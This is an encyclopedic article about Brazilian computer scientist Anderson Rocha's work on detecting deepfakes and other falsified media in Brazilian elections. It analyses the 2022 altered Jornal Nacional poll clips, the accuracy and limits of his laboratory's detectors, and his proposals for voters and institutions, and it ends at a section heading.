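# Anderson Rocha on deepfakes and disinformation in Brazilian elections

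## Anderson Rocha and the altered news broadcasts of 2022

Anderson Rocha is a Brazilian computer scientist who works on detecting falsified images, video and documents. He is a full professor of artificial intelligence and digital forensics at the University of Campinas (Unicamp), in the state of São Paulo, and heads its artificial intelligence laboratory, Recod.ai. He joined the faculty in 2009, took over the laboratory in 2014 and directed the university's Institute of Computing from 2019 to 2023, according to his Unicamp page, *Anderson Rocha*. The laboratory has about 350 collaborators worldwide, according to his 2025 lecture slides, *Disinformation Detection*.

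Two public agencies have paid for much of Rocha's work on falsified media. FAPESP, the research agency of São Paulo state, funds Horus, a project on detecting synthetic media that runs from 2024 to 2029. It earlier gave about R$1.9 million to Déjà vu, his project on checking the integrity of mixed collections of data. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, supported him between 2016 and 2024 through two programmes, MediFor and SemaFor, the second of which aimed to produce tools that detect manipulated images and video automatically. Rocha therefore has a stake in the detection software he recommends, because his own laboratory builds software of that kind. The fullest record of his views on the 2022 election also appeared in a magazine that FAPESP publishes. These ties are relevant when weighing his views, though they don't make him wrong.

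The dispute over the 2022 videos is partly about terminology. A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The name combines "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the technique, and "fake". Brazil's public news agency still used much the same definition in October 2026, in a report carried by Rondônia Dinâmica's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026). A shallowfake is a recording falsified without AI, by ordinary editing such as cutting and reordering. Synthetic media is any image, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive with it. For example, a 2021 Samsung commercial in which the presenter Maísa acts alongside herself as a child is synthetic media, though it deceived no one. A generator is a program that produces synthetic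 media, and a detector is a program that estimates whether a recording is real or falsified. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) is the Brazilian court that runs national elections and writes the rules for campaign advertising.

### Forgeries before AI

One of the first cases Rocha analysed was an election forgery on a sheet of paper. In 2009 the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* printed what looked like a police file on Dilma Rousseff, then a government minister preparing to run for president. The story with it tied her to an alleged plot by an armed group to kidnap a minister of the military dictatorship in 1969. Rocha and a colleague, Siome Goldenstein, showed that the file was forged, as Unicamp (2013) recounted in its newspaper. The Folha group later admitted its mistake.

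Rocha told the same newspaper in 2013 that his interest in the field went back to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when press reports said the plotters had hidden messages in photographs. Nobody ever proved this, but he wanted to know how a photograph could carry a message. In that interview he also warned that powerful editing tools were turning ordinary users into potential experts at manipulating the truth, a warning he has since repeated in various forms. He said a forensic analyst has to answer two questions about a viral picture, whether someone has altered it and, if so, where it came from. His group was working on the second question by comparing near-identical copies and tracing them back to a common ancestor.

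No interview in which Rocha discussed the 2018 presidential campaign has come to light. The nearest text is *Counteracting the contemporaneous proliferation of digital forgeries and fake news*, an article he published with Ferreira, Carvalho and colleagues in 2019. The visual falsehoods of that campaign were mostly simple. Castilho (2020), in *O uso de fake news nas eleições de 2018*, collected examples from two fact-checking agencies, including a video of the television journalist Datena edited to look like an endorsement of Jair Bolsonaro's party, invented covers of the news magazine *Veja*, and a photograph of a woman embracing Bolsonaro's opponent, Fernando Haddad, with a false caption naming her as a well-known reporter.

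Before the runoff of October 2022, Tai Nalon of the fact-checking agency Aos Fatos told the International Fact-Checking Network that misinformation in video was "much more prevalent" than in the 2018 presidential election.

### Two polls read out backwards

*Jornal Nacional*, on the Globo network, is Brazil's biggest news programme. During the 2022 campaign it presented the polls that Globo commissioned from the research institute Ipec, and these showed President Bolsonaro trailing former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The first, released on 15 August, put Lula at 44% and Bolsonaro at 32%.

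Within two days Aos Fatos was debunking a clip in which the presenter Renata Vasconcellos appeared to give those two results the other way round. Cruz (2026) transcribed the clip in full in *A primeira deepfake eleitoral no Brasil*. Bolsonaro has 44%, "with a margin of error of 42 to 46", and Lula has 32%, with a margin of 30 to 34, followed by the minor candidates, the blank votes and the undecided. The bar chart beside the presenter matches the voice and uses the programme's colours and nearly the same lettering. The one technical slip Cruz points to is an abrupt jump to a close-up of the chart, where the real programme would have made a smooth transition.

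Estimates of how many people saw the video vary widely by platform. Pacheco (2022), in *1st election deepfake shows false numbers in presidential poll*, reported that it stayed on YouTube for about 12 hours and drew 1,400 views, that it also circulated in WhatsApp groups, and that a complaint about it reached the TSE's disinformation alert system and the public prosecutors. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Deepfake*, the late 2022 magazine article for which Rocha was interviewed, cites a count of 2.5 million views on TikTok for an August clip with inverted results. The count came from Comprova, a fact-checking project run by journalists from 43 Brazilian media outlets. The two accounts may not describe exactly the same file.

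Another clip used the same trick in September. On the 12th, Ipec's *Disputa pela Presidência da República segue estável* (2022) gave Lula 46% and Bolsonaro 31%. The clip, with Vasconcellos and her co-presenter William Bonner, reversed the figures. CIMPLE Explorer (2022), a database of fact-checks, preserves the wording that the news site UOL examined on 19 September. That wording includes the remark that the race "remains stable", which was Ipec's own summary of the real poll. CIMPLE Explorer also records that on 11 October, between the two rounds of voting, Aos Fatos checked a further edited *Jornal Nacional* clip that showed Bolsonaro in the lead.

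### Deepfake or shallowfake?

The day after the September clip spread, *Jornal Nacional* warned viewers that the video was a deepfake. Most academic writers have used the same word. Cruz calls the August clip the first widely documented electoral deepfake in Brazil. Souza (2023), in *Fake news política no Brasil*, also calls it a deepfake, citing the perfect match between the presenter's lips and a voice identical to hers. Góis, in a master's dissertation at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, gathered videos and news about deepfakes from Twitter during the campaign and studied the *Jornal Nacional* ones.

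Bruno Sartori, a journalist and scriptwriter, disagreed. Correio Braziliense (2022) described him as one of the main Brazilian names working with the technology. His company, FaceFactory, makes synthetic media for advertisers and for television comedy, some of it on Globo itself. He told Pesquisa FAPESP that, in his analysis, the makers of the poll videos had cut up the audio and reversed its order without using AI, which makes the clips shallowfakes.

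Sartori's reading deserves more weight than the number of people who disagree with it would suggest. Both clips are exact swaps, so the forger could have used only words that Vasconcellos had already spoken on air, including the names and percentages. In the August clip, each margin of error stays with its original percentage, as it would if the forger had exchanged the two names and left the rest alone. Lip synchronisation, Souza's main evidence, does not settle much, since the mouth stays in time with the voice if the editor cuts picture and sound together, and a close-up of a chart hides the mouth. But someone with a voice generator might also have chosen to swap the numbers, because a plausible poll is easier to believe than an invented one. Neither Cruz, who studied the clip's framing, graphics and narration, nor Souza, who wrote an essay on political imagery, ran a forensic test on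 the file.

Rocha did not say for certain whether the altered videos were deepfakes. "It could be deepfake technology that was used in these videos," he told Pesquisa FAPESP, adding that only a more detailed analysis could tell. "For us, what is important is knowing that they are fake," he said. This position is consistent with the two questions of 2013, which were whether someone has altered a recording and where it came from, not whether they used AI to alter it.

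### How such a video comes together

His refusal to guess also makes sense given how he thinks people make these videos. Rocha explained in the 2022 interview that they usually work in two stages. First they use a deepfake platform to swap one face for another or to match a mouth's movements to new words. Then they finish the video in ordinary editing software.

The first stage was still laborious in 2022. The algorithms find the face in the source video and map its main points, such as the height of the eyes and the movement of the mouth in speech, so that the copied features can follow them. In October, Correio Braziliense reported that the technique required advanced knowledge of AI. Sartori explained that training a good imitation takes many images and audio recordings of the person, and that the better programs have advanced settings that the user must get right to avoid visible flaws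 in the face and a robotic voice. He expected the programs to become lighter, smarter and more accessible over the following years.

The second stage is the same work that goes into a shallowfake, so traces of cutting do not rule out AI. The abrupt jump that Cruz noticed in the August clip would fit equally well with a video edited entirely by hand or a synthetic voice laid over real footage and then trimmed. The false bar chart does not help distinguish the two, because somebody could have redrawn it in a graphics program in either case. An analyst would have to look for traces of the first stage.

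The first stage, where there was one, tends to leave traces. The added face may differ in lighting or contrast from the surrounding footage. Pesquisa FAPESP compares this to pasting a face from one photograph onto another when the lighting and the way the cameras captured it were different. Rocha had used nearly the same example for still pictures nine years earlier, explaining that if you combine a person photographed in sunshine with one photographed in shade, their skin will show two kinds of light in what is supposed to be one scene.

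### What depends on the label

Whether the altered broadcasts were made with AI hardly matters to a voter. The figures were false either way, and they could be checked without forensic analysis because Globo had the original broadcasts and Ipec had published its numbers. Sartori, who had professional reasons to think highly of deepfakes, said that a well-made shallowfake has just as much potential to deceive. Legal complaints in 2022 could also proceed without establishing whether AI was used. When Lula's coalition went to court over a different video, which placed Ipec at the same address as the Lula Institute, it argued that the video's purpose was to discredit the polls, Brasil de Fato reported.

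The label matters for detection, though. The detector that Rocha and colleagues published in April 2022 looks for manipulated faces and marks the altered regions. In tests, it was right about 88% of the time on low-resolution video and 95% on sharper footage. If Sartori was right, the *Jornal Nacional* clips show Vasconcellos's real face, filmed in the real studio, so even a perfect face detector would find nothing wrong with it. That result would not mean the video was genuine. Comparing a video with the original catches both kinds of fake, but a recording of a private conversation or an invented speech may have no original.

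The word "deepfake" now also matters for statistics and the law. The fact-checking agency Lupa counted at least 554 deepfakes in the first-round campaign of 2026, a total that by definition excludes content made by cut-and-paste editing. In a July 2026 decision quoted by Correio Braziliense (2026), a judge relied on a TSE precedent from a case about AI-altered images and voices. Under that precedent, such tampering for electoral ends is unlawful whether or not it could mislead a voter.

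### Rocha's warnings in 2022

One of Rocha's concerns that year was that many free phone apps store large amounts of their users' data, which can then be passed on for other purposes, including training deepfake software. Plenty of footage of politicians and news presenters has always been available, and the apps extend the same exposure to people who are not famous. He advised people to treat whatever reaches them on social networks with suspicion at first and to check where it came from. In his remarks that year, he did not predict that deepfakes would decide the election, and he did not cite the two clips as proof that deepfakes had become widespread.

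Rocha's concerns extended beyond elections. He said that doctored videos of military exercises had already appeared in other countries, with the number of missiles multiplied to suggest greater strength. Such fakes don't involve faces, which helps explain why a defence agency was funding research into manipulated media in general. On 19 December 2022, seven weeks after the runoff, the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP followed up with a short video, *What is deepfake?*, in which Rocha explains to a general audience how the technology works, its applications and its risks.

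Rocha also warned about the limits of deepfake detectors, including those of his competitors. He said most of them look for marks left by particular well-known programs, such as a characteristic error in how one platform synchronises mouths. This works while forgers use those programs, but the marks are much harder to find when the analyst does not know which generator made a video, and "new applications are constantly being developed," Rocha said.

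## How the detectors work and where they fail

A forger can defeat most detectors by switching to an unfamiliar generator, so Rocha's group looked for signs that any generator would leave. He told Pesquisa FAPESP that "regardless of the program, some noise will be left behind", and that it would not match the rest of the image.

### The 2022 detector

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a program in *Detect and Locate*. Rocha worked on it with five researchers at City University of Hong Kong, and a journal published the final version of the paper in April 2022.

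The program finds the face in a video frame and crops the picture around it. A neural network then extracts features from the crop, from fine detail to larger shapes, and uses them for two tasks.

One task is to predict the picture's noise, the faint grain that a camera sensor leaves in every image. To get training examples, the researchers smoothed each face with a filter and subtracted the result from the original, leaving only the grain. The grain is fairly even in a genuine picture. A generator disturbs it, and so does blending a new face into old footage, which leaves the face and its surroundings with different grain.

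The other task is to draw a map of the altered region. Each fake in the training data came with a mask that was white where the forger had changed the picture and black elsewhere, and the network learned to reproduce these masks. The researchers call this the semantic clue, because it depends on the content of the picture. Rocha described it as a flaw in colour, texture or shape. The map shows an analyst where to look. The program also multiplies its features by the map before classifying the picture, so suspicious areas count for more.

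The researchers trained and tested the detector on FaceForensics++, a standard research collection of 1,000 real videos and 4,000 fakes. Two of the four programs used to make the fakes swap one person's face for another's, and the other two change a person's expression. The test set had 112,000 faces, half of them real, but they came from only 700 videos. The paper reports 84.8% accuracy on heavily compressed video and 98.4% on lightly compressed video. Rocha quoted 88% and 95%, and neither the paper nor the magazine explains the difference.

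The two clues added less than Rocha's description suggests. A standard network without them scored 83.6% and 98.0% on the same videos. Kong and colleagues measured each clue's contribution using AUC (area under the curve), the percentage chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real face. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. On low-quality faces, the standard network scored 84.4. Adding only the noise clue lowered this to 82.2, adding only the map raised it to 86.9, and adding both raised it to 87.1, so nearly all the gain came from the map.

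The detector also made many false alarms on low-quality video, where a version without the noise clue wrongly flagged 44% of real faces and missed 8% of fakes. Those error rates fit its reported accuracy of 84.6% only if fakes outnumbered real faces four to one in the researchers' calculation. With equal numbers, accuracy would be about 74%.

The detector's bigger weakness was that it performed much worse on unfamiliar test sets, a problem Rocha had pointed out in other people's detectors. When the researchers trained a version on fakes from a single face-swapping program, its AUC fell from above 99 to an average of 63 across six unfamiliar sets, though every rival in the comparison did worse. Rocha said in 2022 that the next step was to test the detector on fakes from more programs. The detector is now mainly of historical interest, although Rocha still used it in his 2025 lecture slides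 as an example of searching for "unseen telltales".

### Mixing styles of forgery

Open-set detection means detecting fakes from generators that were not represented in the detector's training data. *Open-Set Deepfake Detection* (Kong, Luo and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem directly. Rocha was again one of the researchers, this time with colleagues in Singapore and China. The premise, as he put it in July 2026, is that nobody knows in advance all the ways someone could falsify content.

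To see how existing detectors fail, the team first trained three standard networks on FaceForensics++ and tested them on four other collections. The networks still recognised most real faces, and most of their mistakes were fakes that they classified as real. The features a network detects in real faces are much the same across collections, while those in fakes vary with the forgery method. The researchers concluded that a detector needs to be trained on a wider range of fakes, and that they could produce this range without collecting more fakes.

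"Style" has a precise meaning here, namely the average and the spread of the numbers with which the network represents a face. Let F be those numbers for a face forged with one program and G the numbers for a face forged with another, and let μ be their average and σ their standard deviation. During training the program picks a random weight δ between 0 and 1 and calculates:

- γ = δσ(F) + (1 − δ)σ(G)
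- η = δμ(F) + (1 − δ)μ(G)
- mixed face = γ × (F − μ(F)) / σ(F) + η

The last line replaces the first face's style with a blend of both faces' styles. The result resembles the output of a generator that doesn't exist. The program does this only during training, about half the time, and never to real faces.

The network is trained to place real faces close to a common centre and fakes further away. A fake from an unknown generator should then stand out by its distance from the centre, even if it resembles no fake the network has seen. Rocha stressed this use of real faces to Acácio (2026) in *O fim do jogo para as deepfakes?*, which describes the program as learning normal patterns of skin texture, lighting and shadow. The detector still needs fakes to learn from, however, and they come from the same four programs as in 2022.

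The researchers also avoided retraining the whole network. They froze a large image model that had already learned what pictures generally look like, and trained only small modules added to it. In the stronger version, these modules have 2.9 million adjustable numbers, compared with 303 million in the model itself. In a test with a smaller model, full retraining gave an average AUC of 68 on unfamiliar forgery programs, while training only the modules gave 84. Full retraining seems to overwrite general learning that helps the model detect new fakes.

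### What the 90% measures

The Brazilian press covered the open-set detector in mid-2026. In June the magazine Superinteressante published *Pesquisadores da Unicamp criam modelo que detecta deepfakes inéditos* (2026), by Juliana Vicentini. FAPESP lists a science journalist of that name as a scholarship holder on Rocha's Horus project, so the article was probably not independent reporting. In July Acácio reported that the detector had reached 90% on unfamiliar databases.

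The matching figure in the paper is an average AUC of 90.17 over six collections that the detector had not seen in training. AUC measures how well a detector ranks videos by suspicion, so the figure does not mean that the program gets nine videos in ten right, as most readers would assume. To label videos as real or fake, someone also has to choose a score above which a video counts as fake. The equal error rate is the error rate when that score is set so that the detector is wrong equally often about real videos and fake ones. Here it averaged 16.7%, or about one video in six.

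| Collection | AUC | Equal error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeeperForensics-1.0 | 99.6 | 1.5% |
| Face Forensics in the Wild | 97.2 | 9.8% |
| CelebDF-v2 | 93.2 | 16.3% |
| WildDeepfake | 87.2 | 19.5% |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge, preview | 83.1 | 25.8% |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge | 80.7 | 27.5% |
| Average | 90.2 | 16.7% |

The detector's performance varies widely around the average, and on the hardest collection it is wrong more than a quarter of the time. For single frames from three of the collections, Kong and colleagues reported plain accuracy of 73% to 88%. The style mixing did help with the problem it was meant to solve, reducing the share of fakes the detector missed on CelebDF-v2 from 31% to 23%.

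These collections were unfamiliar to the detector, but they date from about 2019 to 2021, before the video generators that a forger would use in 2026. The researchers also tested the detector on DF40, a more recent collection covering 40 methods of forgery. The AUC was about 90 on face swaps and on wholly invented faces, but 71 on re-enactment, where a forger makes a real person's face move differently. This gap is worrying for elections because re-enactment is a natural way to make a candidate appear to say something new.

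Rocha told Acácio in July 2026 that he expected the remaining 10% of error to halve within six months to a year, which means between January and July 2027. Acácio's article appeared on 8 July on Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet. The forecast will be hard to check unless Rocha says which measure he meant. If he meant AUC, he was predicting about 95 on the same six collections. That would be a large gain by recent standards, since the best rival in the 2024 paper's comparison scored less than one point below his group's detector.

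### Tools that explain a verdict

*FakeScope*, a March 2025 preprint, presents a model that judges whether AI generated an image and explains its judgement in words, which gives a journalist more to work with than a score alone. Recod.ai developed the model with researchers in China. They trained it on 2 million instructions, produced jointly by people and AI models, that pair images with questions and answers about signs of fabrication. The model can also give a probability that an image is fake, although they did not train it on numerical scores. The researchers acknowledge that their method still depends on commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4V.

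The explanations are useful because an editor can check them, for example by looking at a flag the model describes as distorted. But a language model can also write a fluent, convincing explanation for a wrong verdict, and an editor may trust it more than they should.

Pixel-Inconsistency, another of the laboratory's tools, detects edits using traces of the camera's colour processing. Most camera sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the camera calculates the missing colours from neighbouring pixels, which leaves a regular pattern across the whole picture. *Pixel-Inconsistency Modeling for Image Manipulation Localization* (2023) explains how edits break this pattern and how a detector can find the breaks. Many earlier methods needed information about how the camera's colour filters were arranged, which an analyst can rarely find out for a video from a social network. Pixel-Inconsistency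 does not depend on faces, so it can be applied to smoke, buildings or missiles.

### The explosion at Haifa

In March 2026 journalists at the news agency AFP asked Recod.ai to check a video that supposedly showed a bomb exploding in the Israeli port of Haifa. The request came through Witness, an organisation that helps people film and publish evidence of human rights abuses. Mateus de Padua Vicente, one of Rocha's doctoral students, ran the video through several tools and concluded that it was probably fake, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra fake news* (2026).

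The tool Vicente described can analyse only still images, so he had to work frame by frame. In his report, he identified the frames most likely to be artificial. The smoke trail was too smooth and had no texture, and the light on it did not seem to match the position of the sun. The buildings in the background were blurred, and the explosion blurred at the moment it happened. The Pixel-Inconsistency tool highlighted the smoke, which someone may have added with AI.

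"Probably" seems the right word. Cheap phones and repeated compression also produce blur and missing texture, so the mismatch in the light is stronger evidence than the rest. The magazine gives no confirmation from another source, such as a second recording of the port, so the case shows how the laboratory reaches a verdict but not how often its verdicts are right.

Pesquisa FAPESP describes another video, in which Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, seemed to suggest that he planned to outlaw Hezbollah. FakeScope found a distorted flag and problems at the edges of the image. A third tool, which analyses facial biometrics, flagged unnatural facial movements and a wristwatch that changed model. Vicente said that real cases like these expose limitations that do not appear in research databases.

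### Why 90% can still mean mostly false alarms

Even if a detector really were right nine times in ten, its usefulness would depend on how many of the videos it checks are fake. If it checked 1,000 videos, 50 of them fake, and was right 90% of the time on both real and fake videos, it would catch 45 of the fakes and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 real videos. Only about a third of the 140 flagged videos would be fake. With the open-set detector's average equal error rate of 16.7%, the share would be about a fifth.

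A detector's flags are more reliable when the videos are already under suspicion. If half the videos a fact-checker sends to the laboratory are fake, nine out of ten flags from the 90% detector would be correct. The same program could be useful to an analyst but work poorly as an automatic filter for everything people receive on their phones, which matters for the WhatsApp filter Rocha would like to see.

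False alarms are also a particular problem in a campaign, because a candidate caught on a genuine recording could cite the detector's mistake as proof that the recording is fake.

### Outside tests

All the accuracy figures so far come from the detectors' developers. There is no known independent test of Recod.ai's tools on material that circulated online. The closest Brazilian work, *Além do Desempenho*, assessed how well five leading detectors work on new data, handle altered images and explain their results, and how efficiently they use computing power. It found significant advances but critical limitations.

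A Reuters test of a Meta detector gives some idea of what can happen outside the laboratory. Meta launched the detector alongside its image generator Muse Image, which hides an invisible watermark in each picture's pixels for the detector to find. iMasters' *Meta tropeça no próprio detector de IA* (2026) reported that the detector was wrong in 55% of cases after Reuters cropped the pictures. The result doesn't bear directly on Rocha's figures, because his detectors look for traces of forgery and do not need a watermark. But cropping is an ordinary edit that any user might make before sharing a picture. Rocha's original objection also applies to watermarks, since a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add them.

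### Compression, cuts and sound

Compression is a more serious problem for Rocha's own detectors. Messaging apps and social networks shrink videos to save data, which removes the fine detail that holds grain and pixel patterns. Kong and colleagues measured the effect by training the open-set detector on three forgery programs and testing it on a fourth. It was right 82% of the time on lightly compressed faces and 71% on heavily compressed ones. It also did worse as the researchers added blur, noise or darkness, especially at the strongest settings. A video may therefore become harder to check as it spreads through WhatsApp groups. Asking the sender for the earliest available copy could help more than a better detector.

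Detectors can also fail on shallowfakes, because even a sharp copy may contain no altered face to find. Pixel-Inconsistency might in principle catch a false chart pasted over a broadcast such as *Jornal Nacional*, but this is difficult because genuine news programmes also lay graphics over their camera footage, and those would break the pattern too.

A detector has to compare one moment of a video with the next to find a cut, and these detectors do little of that. The open-set detector scores a video by averaging the scores of its separate frames, which its designers name as a limitation. They also warn that unbalanced training data may make detectors less reliable for some demographic groups. The detectors do not analyse sound, so they would have nothing to examine if a cloned voice were played over footage with no visible face.

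Vicente's doctorate is meant to fill part of this gap. According to *Deepfake Detection*, FAPESP's summary of his scholarship, he will look for flaws that appear over time and mismatches between sound and picture, such as a facial expression that does not fit the emotion in the voice. The scholarship began in September 2025 and runs until August 2029.

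## What Rocha proposes for voters, fact-checkers and institutions

Rocha does not expect detectors alone to protect voters. In 2022 he told Pesquisa FAPESP that software can help, but voters should start with suspicion and check their sources. In 2026 he added that voters need a checking tool inside WhatsApp. His laboratory also analyses videos for journalists and has lent a detector to the police forces of Congress. Rocha has not set out detailed proposals for fact-checkers or institutions, so the evidence of what he favours for them is mostly this laboratory work.

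### Suspicion and source-checking

Rocha's advice to voters, unlike his detectors, works on any kind of fake, including the reversed Ipec polls of 2022. Ferreira reported in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (2026) that fact-checkers still recommended vigilance in April 2026.

Looking things up is harder for some voters than for others. In May 2024 Witness, the human rights organisation that passed the Haifa video to Recod.ai, held a workshop on synthetic media in São Paulo. Drawing on the workshop, Burle (2024) reported in *Fortalecendo a verdade na era das mídias sintéticas no Brasil* that people on the poor outskirts of cities mostly go online by phone, and can use Facebook and WhatsApp even without a data package. Someone whose data has run out may therefore be able to open a forwarded video but not the newspaper page that debunks it. Forwarded videos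 also arrive without the original poster's name, so there may be no obvious source to check.

Rocha's warning about free apps offers less protection in an election, because forgers do not need an app's data to imitate journalists and celebrities, who are often on camera. According to Rondônia Dinâmica, the most common deepfakes in the first-round campaign of 2026 included journalists announcing invented news and celebrities endorsing candidates.

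There is no known measure of how many voters follow either piece of advice. The workshop group on disinformation saw media education as a long-term solution. According to FAPESP's *Promoting Digital Media Trust against Mis/Disinformation*, the science journalist at Rocha's laboratory plans social media and multimedia work, but mainly to publicise the results of Horus, which is different from teaching people to check a source.

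### A checker inside WhatsApp

Rocha described the WhatsApp tool to Acácio in July 2026, in an interview for the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. A user would click on a video and ask for a check, and the program would warn them if the video seemed fake.

Because people would mostly submit videos they already doubt, this design avoids part of the false-alarm problem that an automatic filter would have. But someone has to doubt the video first, and a voter who is delighted by a clip of a rival candidate confessing to a crime has little reason to submit it.

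The program currently runs on servers, and Rocha's first goal is to make it light enough to run quickly on a phone. Users would then also not have to upload private messages. The stronger version of the open-set detector needs its whole image model to run, which would take about 600 megabytes at two bytes per number. Engineers can shrink such a model by storing its numbers less precisely or by training a smaller model to imitate it, but both methods usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

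The first filter is for scams rather than deepfakes. Rocha's examples were fake lovers, appeals for donations and requests to deposit money for a relative. FAPESP's *Horus* lists deepfake detection and phishing detection as two of the project's eight applications. Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords, personal data or money. According to FAPESP's *Data collection and baselines implementation for phishing detection*, an undergraduate supervised by Rocha is collecting fraudulent and ordinary messages from services such as SMS and WhatsApp until February 2027. The student will also test established methods on them, including some based on how often words and short sequences occur.

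A scam filter could catch some deepfakes without analysing the video. In March 2025 scammers used a deepfake of the footballer Paulo Henrique Ganso to promise free Fluminense shirts and send fans to a page requesting personal data and money for postage. The link and the request for payment might be enough to identify the fraud. A false poll usually has neither, so progress on scams will not necessarily help to build an election filter. The deepfake filter was not known to have been released by early December 2026, more than a month after the runoff.

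Three computer science students at the University of São Paulo have built a simpler tool, Pesquisa FAPESP reported in April 2026. People can forward a suspicious text, video, audio recording or link to their program, *Tá Certo Isso AI?*, on WhatsApp. It uses language models such as Gemini and GPT, but checks claims only against sources the students consider reliable, such as fact-checking agencies. For example, it used reports from the news site G1 and the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* to debunk a message about a fee for a free driving licence scheme in Paraná. If it can't verify something, it notifies the user.

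The students' approach could expose a poll with reversed results however the forger made it, because the real numbers are public. It would be less useful for a supposed secret recording that no journalist had yet examined. A detector could analyse that recording straight away, so the two tools would complement each other.

Rocha's filter would also need to handle sound, which his group's published detectors do not. Magaly Prado, a journalist who has written a book on AI and disinformation, pointed out in the 2022 article that fake audio spreads easily on WhatsApp. If the filter gave no warning about a cloned voice or a shallowfake, some users would probably take that as confirmation that the recording was genuine.

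### Analysing videos for journalists

Rocha told Pesquisa FAPESP that the laboratory received 20 suspect videos through Witness in all of 2025 and had analysed about 10 more in the first months of 2026. Some involved politicians or senior officials. He thought the increase suggested that more of this material was circulating. Lupa had also found a sharp rise in its own checks, but the laboratory's numbers are too small to show much on their own. They could also have risen because more journalists had heard that the laboratory could help.

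Rocha said the laboratory had also helped G1 and Lupa with fact-checks, though he did not describe any of the cases. In April the magazine reported that Recod.ai expected to formalise a partnership with Lupa for the election.

The partnership went ahead through VigIA, a Lupa project that monitored the use of AI in the campaign. The team ran three detection tools on each suspicious post, and researchers then reviewed the results, according to Rondônia Dinâmica. Human review is a sensible safeguard because a person can weigh context that a detector misses.

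VigIA collected 1,941 suspicious posts between 16 August and 28 September. When Lupa published its report on 1 October, three days before the first-round vote, the team had analysed 972 of them, about half, and confirmed AI use in 920. Over the 44-day collection period, the project averaged about 44 posts collected and 22 analysed per day.

The backlog probably grew as the vote approached. Correio do Brasil's *IA é usada sem identificação em contas oficiais de candidatos* (2026) reported 314 suspicious posts from 16 to 26 August. If this was an early VigIA count, as the dates suggest, collection rose from about 29 posts a day to about 49 a day afterwards. The project continued into the runoff campaign, and Lupa's live tracker had reached 1,423 AI-made posts by the day before the 25 October vote, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026).

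The team confirmed AI use in 95% of the posts it analysed. A high share was expected because the posts already looked suspicious when the project collected them, so the figure does not measure the tools' accuracy. Judging the tools would require knowing how often they disagreed with one another and how often the reviewers overruled them.

During the campaign, VigIA gave the public a detailed picture of AI's role in it that 20 videos a year could not have provided. It was less useful to a voter who had just received a video and wanted to know whether it was fake. Cristina Tardáguila, Lupa's founder, said in 2022 that detection tools should shorten the time between the sharing of a falsehood and the publication of a check. By that standard, the number of posts awaiting analysis matters as much as the tools' accuracy.

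### A detector for Congress

Recod.ai has lent its deepfake detection tool to the legislative police of the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate, Pesquisa FAPESP reported in April 2026. These forces provide security for the two houses and investigate crimes committed there. According to the magazine, the tool analyses facial biometrics in videos of well-known people, which suits an institution whose members are often filmed. Congress can also use it to check sensitive videos without sending them to an outside laboratory.

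By early December 2026, no account had emerged of how often the police had used the tool or what they had found. The tool may become outdated as new generators appear, so the police would need regular updates. They would also need someone trained to interpret the results.

Independence is also a problem, because the police work for the two houses and many of the legislators whose videos they might examine were candidates in October 2026. If the police declared an embarrassing recording of a senator fake, the senator's opponents would have good reason to ask for a second opinion. The finding would be more credible if the police published their evidence and let an outside laboratory repeat the analysis.

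### Private messages spread first

Nunes Marques, the president of the TSE, warned in May 2026 that a deepfake released on the eve of the runoff could reach millions of voters before any court ruled on it. Fact-checkers face the same problem, especially in private chats, where they may not see the video until someone sends it to them.

Public posts are easier to deal with. In March 2022 Facebook and YouTube removed a deepfake in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seemed to tell his people to lay down their arms. But removing a public post doesn't remove the copies people have already saved and forwarded.

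Analysis by a laboratory or by the police in Congress therefore comes too late for many of the people who receive a fake privately. Source-checking and the WhatsApp filter are more promising because the recipient can use them before forwarding a message. But even an instant warning might not stop someone who shares a video because they like what it says. Participants at the Witness workshop observed that badly made falsehoods had gone viral since 2018 for reasons other than their quality.

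People can also switch apps. While studying anti-vaccine material on Telegram, Rocha's laboratory found that several groups had moved there from WhatsApp because Telegram was less monitored. A filter that only the recipient sees would give groups less reason to move, but it would not help people who receive the same video on another app. Rocha has not explained in any known interview how his proposals would keep up with private sharing.

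### Doubt about true recordings

Advising people to suspect everything could also make them doubt real recordings. Burle reported that the workshop's disinformation group thought the greatest danger of AI-made disinformation was scepticism about reality, together with the pollution of public debate. People may reject true information that does not fit their politics, and to escape responsibility, some have already claimed that a recording was made with AI. A specialist quoted in *IA nas eleições* (2026), an article on the Brazilian news site Acessa.com, made a similar point about people distrusting what is true.

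A made-up example shows how general suspicion can lead voters to reject many true videos along with a few fakes. Suppose a voter sees 100 political videos, 10 of them fake, and believes 80% of each kind, or 8 fakes and 72 true videos. If she becomes more suspicious of everything and believes only half of each kind, that falls to 5 fakes and 45 true videos. She rejects 3 more fakes, but also 27 more true videos.

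Rocha's advice is better than this because he also tells people to check the source. Checking can confirm that a recording is real, for example if the full speech is on a broadcaster's website. But people may remember to be suspicious and skip the checking, which takes more effort. Rocha has not answered this objection in any known interview.

Detectors are less helpful for defending a true recording, because a clean result does not prove that a video is genuine. Likewise, the 52 posts that VigIA analysed without confirming the use of AI are not necessarily genuine. To show that a recording is genuine, a journalist needs other evidence, such as the original file, the person who filmed it or a second recording of the same event.

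## The electoral court's rules and the campaigns of 2024 and 2026

Judges also need to know whether a recording is genuine, because the TSE restricts the use of AI in campaign advertising. Brazil had no federal law on AI before the municipal elections of 2024, so the court wrote its own rules, as Santano (2025) explains in *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*. No interview from 2024 or 2026 has been found in which Rocha discusses these rules or AI regulation.

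### Labels and bans in 2024

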